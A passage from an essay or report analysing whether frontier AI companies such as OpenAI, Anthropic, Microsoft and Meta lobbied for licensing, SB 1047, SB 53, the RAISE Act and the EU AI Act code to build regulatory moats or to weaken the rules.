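The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped for a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open source. That autumn Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun expected people to eventually get most of their information through AI systems, so he thought control of those systems by a few companies would itself be a catastrophe. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were stoking fears of human extinction to get laws that would damage it. Ng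 also runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, so he had a stake too.

None of the critics had direct evidence of a motive. Their case depends on how well the proposals suited the companies that made them. The proposals did suit those companies very well in several respects. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and had completed about 600 reviews of sensitive uses. Both companies were therefore already doing much of what a licence would have required.

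Microsoft's data-centre licence is the most suspicious detail in any of the four texts, because a limit on where models may run was unusually convenient for a company that rents out data centres. Microsoft had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips for OpenAI's exclusive use, and OpenAI's models ran on its cloud. If a powerful model may run only in a licensed facility, a business can't simply download an open-weight rival and run it on its own machines. Microsoft also wanted companies to verify who their customers were in sensitive cases, which is hard for a developer that gives its model away. Both rules also have a safety reason, because a data centre's operator can cut off a dangerous user or shut down a misbehaving model. Microsoft said, too, that operators of critical infrastructure could license their own facilities.

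Another worrying sign was how much the companies offered to help. Microsoft volunteered to advise on the requirements for a licence as well as on the threshold. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations. And when Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, since there would be fewer of them to watch. (He added that consumers needed enough companies to have a real choice.)

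Two other criticisms of licensing don't depend on anyone's motives. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that it was neither feasible nor effective. As training gets cheaper, they argued, enforcing a licence would eventually require intrusive surveillance of everyone with enough chips. If licensing did work, society would depend on a handful of models, and a flaw in one would appear in thousands of products. They preferred strengthening society's defences against misuse, which help no matter whose model an attacker uses.

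In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, examined whether regulators could carry out licensing. A drug regulator can demand clinical trials, but no comparable test existed for general-purpose models, and experts disagreed about what one should measure. Without such a test, an agency may reject harmless models, approve dangerous ones or borrow its tests from the companies it regulates. They also warned that licensing could work against another aim of AI policy, keeping the market competitive.

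### The case for asking permission

The argument for licensing is that fines and lawsuits come only after the harm. That is acceptable if the company can pay and the victims can recover, but neither would be true if a model helped somebody start an epidemic. Anderljung and colleagues compared frontier AI with aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies need permission before they take large risks with other people's lives or money.

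At the hearing, Hawley favoured lawsuits over a new agency because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate. Liability should appeal to anyone worried about moats, since it costs a careful newcomer little until somebody gets hurt. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic testifying alongside Altman, replied that litigation can take a decade or more. A start-up with few assets also has little to lose in court, however much damage it does. These objections suggest using liability for ordinary harms and licences for catastrophic ones. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework took roughly this approach by including both.

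Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of Guha's point before Guha's paper came out. They wrote that governments should first invest in standards, tests and expert staff, partly to guard against capture. They also thought regulation could strengthen incumbents even with expert regulators, and that its designers should actively fight this. Their suggestions included relying on independent experts and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they have regulated. By their standards, the licences the senators proposed for GPT-4 and similar models would have been premature.

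The objection about falling costs is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues expected that once somebody had found a dangerous capability, regulators could identify cheaper training runs that were likely to reproduce it. That makes sense for safety, but it would gradually extend licensing to the smaller developers that the threshold was supposed to spare. The best reply is probably that delay has value, because if four companies can build a dangerous model this year and 400 can in five years, a licence gives everyone else five years to patch software and stockpile vaccines. This supports temporary licensing at the frontier more than permanent licensing that extends to smaller developers.

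### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

A licensing law was only an idea in the United States, but the European Union was already writing an AI law, and OpenAI asked for quite different things there.

In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported on documents he had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses, and that the AI Act should not classify general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That classification would have brought heavy requirements for documentation, testing and human oversight. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have extended the classification to systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and recommended relying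 on the Act's labelling rules instead. OpenAI told *Time* that EU policymakers had asked for its comments.

Some experts told Wei and colleagues that the same kind of request could be a form of capture, in which industry gets duties moved from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. They also mentioned industry attempts to widen the Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute thresholds, both of which a company trying to build a moat would have resisted.

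OpenAI could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and licences for a future system that can design pathogens. Its paper to the EU concerned GPT-3, which even the keenest supporters of licensing didn't consider a threat to public safety, and OpenAI sent it eight months before Altman testified to the Senate. But in the same month as his testimony, when the debate had moved on to models as capable as GPT-4, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, but he had been objecting to binding duties on products that OpenAI was selling.

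The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, granted OpenAI's main request by not automatically treating general-purpose models as high-risk. Their developers must still provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation unless their models pose systemic risk. The Act doesn't require anyone to get a licence, though the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission.

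Whether OpenAI succeeded depends on what the Act is compared with. The Act is much lighter on OpenAI than it would have been if it had classed every general-purpose model as high-risk, but heavier than the Commission's first draft of 2021, which had no specific rules for such models. Google and Microsoft lobbied in the same direction, so nobody can say how much of the result was due to OpenAI. Judging by the documents, OpenAI was trying to weaken the law.

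### From "enthusiastic" to "disastrous"

Licensing had support in Washington for a while. The law firm Pillsbury named four senators who backed the idea of a federal AI agency at the May 2023 hearing: the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham. When Graham asked him about an agency, Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic".

Congress never turned the Blumenthal-Hawley framework into law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results, but not to wait for approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state laws that followed, such as California's SB 53, ask for transparency and leave the decision to release a model with its developer. (In 2026 the idea came back in another form, as a proposal that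 the government be able to block models.)

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, who was firmly against European-style regulation, asked him about a system in which the government approved AI in advance. Altman answered that such a system would be disastrous for America's lead. He said he still wanted some regulation, as long as it was sensible and didn't slow companies down.

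His reason wasn't entirely new. In 2023, when Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, the first one Altman named was that it might slow American companies and let China or somebody else get ahead. But his priorities had clearly changed. He had justified licences by the power of future models, and by 2025 those models were arriving. OpenAI had warned that February that its systems were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In 2023, Altman had suggested help with biological agents as a threshold for needing a licence.

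### Four explanations

If OpenAI wanted licences mainly as a moat, it should have wanted them more in 2025 than in 2023. In the spring of 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. Two years later several companies had comparable models, and DeepSeek was giving away a strong one. Yet that was when Altman dropped the idea. An American licence wouldn't have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so OpenAI may have decided that licensing would no longer protect it. But a licence could still have kept American businesses from hosting those models. The reversal, the exemptions that Altman asked for and OpenAI's lobbying in Europe together make it unlikely that a moat was OpenAI's main motive.

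The theory is more plausible for Microsoft. It called for the data-centre licence, which closely fitted its business, and endorsed a framework that covered models already on the market. But Microsoft never had to show how much it valued licensing, because no bill came close to passing.

IBM's position is another reason not to treat the established companies as a single bloc. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, told the same hearing that the country didn't need a new agency and should regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. This approach also suited IBM, which wasn't competing to build the largest models. A senator who took large companies' preferences as a guide to the public interest would have heard two of them give opposite answers.

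Sincere concern explains part of the record. Marcus, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, sat next to Altman and told the senators that Altman's fear seemed genuine. Altman also said that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes the most obvious personal motive, though he could still have wanted his company to win. The evidence is better for some of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the British government's AI Safety Institute, and Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage left to work on AI policy outside the industry. If they had proposed licences only to protect OpenAI's profits, they would have had little reason to give up a share of them. Sincerity explains the company's policy less well, because a sincerely worried company would have increased its support for licences as the models became more dangerous.

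A concern for reputation fits OpenAI's behaviour better. Calling for regulation made the company look unusually responsible and required very little of it. Blumenthal said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow the example of OpenAI and IBM. The hearings also gave companies a chance to influence how senators understood the problem. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that some of them made other approaches to governing AI seem unworkable or even anti-American.

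The remaining explanation is that Altman supported a licensing law he didn't expect to pass. Nobody can observe what he expected. Senators from both parties favoured licensing in May 2023, so a law wasn't far-fetched, and its failure looks more inevitable now than it did then. A weaker version of this explanation fits OpenAI well. The company supported strict rules for models that didn't exist yet, but asked for lighter ones when legislators were drafting duties for the models it sold. Altman opposed the stricter rules by the time they would have applied to OpenAI's next products.

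Most likely, then, OpenAI had a real worry, which some of its staff held more firmly than the company did, and was happy to express it while doing so was popular and required no sacrifice. Internal documents could change that judgment, particularly if they showed executives discussing which competitors a licence would stop. Even then, the 2023 proposals wouldn't amount to regulatory capture, because no American developer has ever needed a licence to release a model. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 didn't think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

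## Who fought over SB 1047, and what did they want?

In 2023 companies could praise licensing at little risk, because no licensing bill came close to a final vote. SB 1047 was a better test of what they wanted. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. At the end of August it passed California's Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and its Senate by 30 to 9. It then needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature to become law, but he vetoed it on 29 September.

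Opponents said the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. If so, those companies should have wanted it to pass. Most of them wrote to lawmakers about it, and their letters are evidence of whether they did.

### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but it couldn't have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. A small developer therefore couldn't have become subject to the law just because computing got cheaper, and a low-cost model such as DeepSeek's V3 would have been far below the threshold.

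The rule for modified models concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in the eyes of the law only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million on computing. Below that, the fine-tuner owed nothing. But the original developer still had to test for dangers that later modifications might create, and to take reasonable care that neither the model nor versions derived from it would cause a catastrophe. (The definition of a derived version was oddly drafted. Read literally, it left out copies that somebody had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, including those whose safeguards somebody had cheaply removed. A court could still have found that the original model enabled the harm.)

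SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing the tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown. The shutdown duty would have covered training and the copies the developer controlled, so it wouldn't have applied to open weights on other people's computers.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer couldn't release the model. But the developer judged the risk itself and didn't need an official's permission, so the bill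 was much milder than the licences Altman had proposed.

The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large data centres had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and employers couldn't punish them for it or use contracts to prevent it. This protection extended to warnings about models that the rest of the bill didn't cover.

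The Attorney General could sue for damages and penalties. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If the compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The limits rose with spending on compute, unlike flat costs, which weigh most on small firms.

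### What changed in August

The bill became milder as it went through the legislature. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition of trade groups against the March version, which would have required developers to determine that a model was safe before they began training it. The most important changes came on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the youth movement Encode Justice.

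Calvin seldom identified who had asked for each change, but many of the changes match demands in two earlier letters. Anthropic (2024) sent the committee a "support if amended" letter on 23 July with a long list of requested changes. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, mostly to criticize the bill.

| Change | Who had asked for it or complained | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; no explicit mention of shutdown or deletion as court remedies | Anthropic asked; Andreessen Horowitz complained | Weaker |
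| No penalty of perjury for false statements to the state | Anthropic asked; Andreessen Horowitz complained | Weaker, with less legal risk for start-ups |
| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model is safe | Both criticised the old wording | Weaker |
| Courts weigh the quality of a developer's safety protocol | Anthropic asked | Mixed: rewards good protocols, but could make the leaders' practice the norm |
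| No new Frontier Model Division; an existing agency takes its main powers, under a larger board | Anthropic asked for abolition; Andreessen Horowitz feared the division's discretion | Weaker |
| Permanent exemption for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning | Anthropic asked for a more generous version; Andreessen Horowitz complained of having no threshold | Lower barrier |
| Redacted protocols and audit reports made public | Anthropic asked, for protocols | Stronger, and newcomers can copy them |
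| No uniform price schedules for developers and cloud providers | Anthropic asked; Calvin credits start-ups and larger companies | Weaker, and a large supplier could charge a rival more |
| Tests recorded before release, not specified before training | Anthropic asked | Weaker |
| No separate whistleblowing channels for contractors | Anthropic wanted contractors left out entirely | Weaker |
| Binding rules for auditors, with penalties for false reports; public release of whistleblower complaints | Nobody named | Stronger |
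| Developers answerable only if their model caused or materially enabled the harm | Nobody named, but open-weight developers had worried about this | Weaker, with a lower barrier for open weights |
| Narrower exception for harms from publicly available information | Nobody named | Stronger |
| Planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, moves to the University of California | Nobody named | Lower barrier for academics |

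Most of the changes weakened the bill, and several helped smaller developers. Only two could plausibly have helped large companies against smaller ones. One dropped the price schedules, which would have protected customers who compete with their suppliers, although start-ups disliked the schedules too. The other set out factors for judging reasonable care. It was closer to a barrier to entry, because a court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A newcomer might have had to match practices that Anthropic and others had spent a year refining. But the comparison was only one of several factors, and the protocols would have been public.

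ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener as accepting "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not all it wanted. He kept the identity checks on data-centre customers, the broad whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. ITPro's headline called the process an attempt to "water down" the regulation. That is a fair description of the amendments on enforcement, but nobody can know whether they weakened a bill that would have passed anyway or saved one that would have failed.

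### Why the large developers objected

Fifteen months after Altman recommended licences to the Senate, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require them. In a letter dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Attorney General's powers mainly to argue that the federal government should handle such matters. The letter contained no estimate of what the bill would cost OpenAI.

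A federal law would arguably be better, since a model released in California is available everywhere. But SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so California could have acted first without preventing Congress from taking over. OpenAI also cited its voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal effort it preferred, which is what we would expect if companies use such commitments as cover to avoid binding rules.

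Meta objected to the bill's substance. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June letter in which Meta vice president Rob Sherman complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". According to the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Sherman also argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models by making them liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent.

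Google and Microsoft also wrote long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) lists them with Meta among the technology giants opposing the bill, and notes that the three companies said little about its whistleblower protections. Microsoft had supported a federal licensing framework less than a year earlier.

California requires companies to disclose each quarter their total spending on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on. These disclosures show which companies lobbied on SB 1047, but not how much they spent on it or what they asked for in private. The letters are therefore more useful evidence, even though companies write them knowing that the public may read them.

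### Investors, start-ups and open-source groups

Andreessen Horowitz argued most fully that SB 1047 would entrench large companies. The firm had over $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had a good deal to lose from a law that hurt start-ups. In a letter, it argued that large companies already have many lawyers, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech". Yet in the same letter it cited opposition from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem" as a reason to doubt the bill. If both claims were true, large companies were opposing a bill that would have benefited them.

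Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, organised a letter with the same theme. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports the letter's warning that the bill could "undermine competition" and its complaints about vague language and liability for misuse. More than 140 start-ups signed, according to From the New World, a site that campaigned against the bill. Few could have expected to spend $100 million on a single training run, so most were probably worried about the models they bought or downloaded from others.

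Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source AI, were less hostile. They shared the bill's aim of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. The August amendments didn't satisfy Mozilla, whose *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might still do to open-source AI. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM helped found, argued that burdens on open models would make start-ups more reliant on proprietary ones.

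### The supporters had interests too

Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, among the bill's supporters, and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among its opponents. All three opponents had commercial ties. Ng had a start-up fund, LeCun worked at Meta, and Li had a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. These ties don't refute their arguments, but a governor who heard that "academics opposed the bill" would want to know about them.

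The sponsors' side also had some awkward ties. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI safety testing and might have profited from mandatory audits, and he gave up his stake after critics pointed this out. His centre received money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. These ties would look suspicious to anyone looking for Yandle's bootleggers. But Anthropic refused to support the bill until Wiener amended it, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors having planned it on the company's behalf.

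Some employees broke with their employers over the bill. In September, more than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. Many AI employees hold shares, so the signatories had little financial reason to support a law that would damage their companies. They might have gained from a regulatory moat, but so would the executives at OpenAI, Google and Meta who opposed the bill. In June, another letter, mostly from current and former OpenAI employees, had warned that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. An analysis by the California State Assembly opened with that letter.

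### Did anyone behave like a company seeking a moat?

The table compares what each actor did with what one would expect if the bill was a barrier to entry and everyone understood that.

| Actor | What capture by entry barriers predicts | What the actor did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support, since it could afford compliance and already had a safety framework | Opposed the bill and asked for federal rules |
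| Google | Support, for the same reasons | Opposed the bill |
| Microsoft | Support, especially after endorsing licences | Opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposition, since it published its weights | Opposed the bill |
| Anthropic | Early support, and resistance to exemptions for rivals | Withheld support, asked for milder duties and wider exemptions, then judged the amended bill probably worthwhile |
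| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Unclear: a rich developer, but a newcomer with less safety work behind it | Supported the bill |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Opposition | Opposed the bill |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Opposition, or demands for exemptions | Endorsed the aims and asked for changes |

Meta, the investors and the open-source groups acted as predicted, but they would have done the same if the bill had merely been expensive for them. The opposition from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft is more informative, because a moat should have attracted them. Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", which makes their opposition harder to explain as a fear of new burdens. If he was right, the companies had already accepted the bill's main demands and probably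 disliked being liable for breaking them.

Anthropic is the company most likely to have wanted the bill for competitive reasons. In its second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It complained that some companies still had no safety protocol and others were vague about theirs. Anthropic had published the industry's first such policy, so the law would have made rivals pay for something it was already doing. It also thought the bill would cover "larger entities like Anthropic" and largely exempt smaller ones, so the rivals in question were giants such as Meta rather than start-ups.

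Anthropic's proposed amendments don't look like an attempt to build a regulatory moat. The company wanted the state agency to be able to raise the coverage threshold, so that the law would apply to fewer models over time. It proposed that a fine-tuner should count as a developer only after spending $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the threshold would have been $100 million, ten times higher than in the final bill. Anthropic also argued that the state shouldn't dictate the contents of safety protocols while the science was so young.

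These changes would also have reduced Anthropic's own obligations, so its July letter is better evidence for the critics who worry about weak rules than for the moat theory. But Anthropic also asked that developers remain liable for catastrophes, and it ended up disagreeing publicly with Google, one of its main investors. A company that only wanted weak rules could have joined OpenAI in asking for a federal law.

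Musk's support is harder to interpret. He called the decision "a tough call" in a post on X on 26 August, and said that California should probably pass the bill. His company, xAI, was training models large enough for the bill to cover, and it had published less about its safety practices than OpenAI or Anthropic, so compliance would have required more new work from it. He was also suing OpenAI and had reason to welcome its difficulties. His record is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest. In March 2023 he signed a public call for a pause in training powerful models and incorporated xAI to build them. Sincere concern is the simpler explanation, because SB 1047 would have burdened xAI at least as much as its main rivals, but one post is weak evidence.

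The three largest companies opposed the bill, which means they expected to be worse off with it than without it. They may still have seen some competitive advantage in it, but too little to make up for the liability. They may also have wanted a different kind of barrier, such as a federal licence, which could protect a large developer far better than SB 1047, particularly if government approval made it harder for victims to sue.

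OpenAI's call for federal rules is compatible with that strategy, so the content of the rules matters. Its letter supported three bills in Congress that would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, provided computing resources for researchers, and funded AI education. None of them would have kept out a competitor. OpenAI may have had a stricter federal law in mind, but it didn't ask for one in the letter.

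### Would start-ups and open models have paid anyway?

The claim that the bill would harm companies below its thresholds could be true even if no large company wanted that harm.

Andreessen Horowitz's argument that SB 1047 would directly cover start-ups was weak. The firm noted that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of one model, not to a company's funding. The firm also claimed that at least three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold was for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. A model trained from scratch was covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million.

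The investors had a stronger case about modified models. The version they criticised had no fixed dollar threshold for fine-tuning, so a start-up adapting somebody else's model couldn't be sure the bill wouldn't apply to it. The August amendments mostly solved this problem. The investors also wanted the shutdown duty limited to copies that a developer controls, and the final text clearly includes that limit.

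The bill could still have burdened start-ups indirectly. Suppose Meta wanted to publish the weights of a covered model it had trained. Unlike the developer of a closed model, Meta couldn't rely on filters or user bans to show reasonable care, so the model would have to be acceptably safe even after strangers had removed its safeguards. If Meta decided not to risk publishing it, thousands of start-ups would lose a free model and have to pay OpenAI or Google for access. The thresholds wouldn't help these start-ups, because they were never going to train a covered model themselves.

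How serious this would have been depends on what the models could do. A published model that couldn't help anyone cause mass casualties would have passed, and the bill didn't count harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The burden would have become heavy only when an open model gave real help with a catastrophe, and then there would have been a strong reason to accept the large competitive harm. The period before then is uncertain, because nobody has a reliable test and a cautious legal department may block a harmless release. The open-source groups were right to worry about that period, and Sherman's complaint about missing standards was strongest there.

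### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) gave quite different reasons for rejecting the bill. He objected to choosing models by cost and computing power, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones covered, or more so. He warned that regulating only the biggest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

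The first objection has some merit. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful to a weapon-maker than a huge chatbot. But compute is a practical measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A law that begins with the largest models can later be extended to dangerous small ones. The point about basic functions is less convincing, because the same general-purpose model can write a shopping list and help with a cyberattack. Considering only the developer's intended use would miss the cases SB 1047 was written for.

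Critics had accused the bill of crushing small developers, but Newsom's main complaint was that it didn't cover them. A law based on his reasoning would cover more small companies and could easily become more of a moat. He didn't mention start-ups or open-source AI in his veto message.

The bill's sponsors saw the veto as a victory for large companies. The full headline of Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) also included the phrase "Accountability of Big Tech". In TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. Most of the largest developers did get the outcome they had asked for.

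But calling the veto capture by weak rules requires showing that the companies' influence produced it and that it left the public worse off. Newsom had other people to listen to, including start-ups, academics and members of Congress from his own party. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, and he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones, and lobbying could have swayed him without being mentioned in the veto message. On the public record, the companies' influence on the veto is plausible but unproven.

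Newsom promised to keep working on the problem with outside experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which dropped the mandatory audits and the liability for catastrophes but kept the requirement to publish safety frameworks.

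## What have frontier developers lobbied for since SB 1047?

Within a year of SB 1047's veto, legislators in California, New York and Washington had written new bills to regulate frontier models, and the European Union had published detailed guidance on its AI Act. Each text gave developers a chance to ask for rules that would hurt their competitors, but most asked for lighter rules or for fewer legislatures to make them. Anthropic was the main exception until 2026, when OpenAI also began asking for stricter laws.

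### Two state laws that became milder

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly required developers to disclose information. A version from July 2025 would also have required outside audits from 2030, but the final one didn't. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, summarises the law that Newsom signed that September. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and explain how they protect their models from theft. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest model it covered.

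Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both. The EU code is stricter than SB 53 in some ways, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily asking to do less. But a developer can sign the code without following it, and California would have had to rely on the EU to catch violations. The final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports.

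The same letter asked California to spare smaller developers, because "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Andreessen Horowitz had made almost the same argument against SB 1047. A company that wanted a regulatory moat would be very unlikely to volunteer this argument.

While SB 53, a state transparency bill, was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, said the subpoena covered the group's private communications about SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was investigating whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had funded its critics. That doesn't obviously explain a request for messages about the bill.

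New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it, and she signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual one, and added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

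OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the amended act, though Anthropic had been less enthusiastic about the original. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsors pointed out that it applied only to developers that spent over $100 million on training.

The changes that weakened the laws in the two states all reduced the burden on covered developers without increasing it for anyone else. This is what we would expect from capture by weak rules, if lobbying caused the changes and they left the public worse off. Lobbying is the more likely cause in New York, where the legislature had already passed the stricter version.

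### Who signed Europe's code

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models are too vague to follow without guidance, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act.

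Industry took part in the drafting, and Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts diluted the code until human rights protections were optional. They make this claim in one sentence, within a long list of examples, and don't trace the changes to particular companies. The final text did keep a demanding safety requirement. Developers of the riskiest models must have independent outsiders evaluate the models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

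OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, although Google complained that parts of it could slow Europe down. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, so it gave up an easy way to prove compliance in order to stay free to argue about what the law requires. xAI's choice is harder to explain, because a company that merely wanted weak safety rules would have had more reason to reject the chapter it accepted.

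### Preemption, and what companies offered in exchange

The industry has spent more effort in Washington on federal preemption than on any other question about AI safety law. A developer that asks Congress to override state laws may want one good law instead of fifty different ones, or it may want no law at all. The federal rules it would accept in their place, if any, show which it wants.

In March 2025, OpenAI suggested an exchange that Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) describes as regulatory relief in return for collaboration with the government. The collaboration would have been voluntary. House Republicans later put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, without any federal safety rules to fill the gap. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to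 keep the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in *The New York Times* and asked for a national transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

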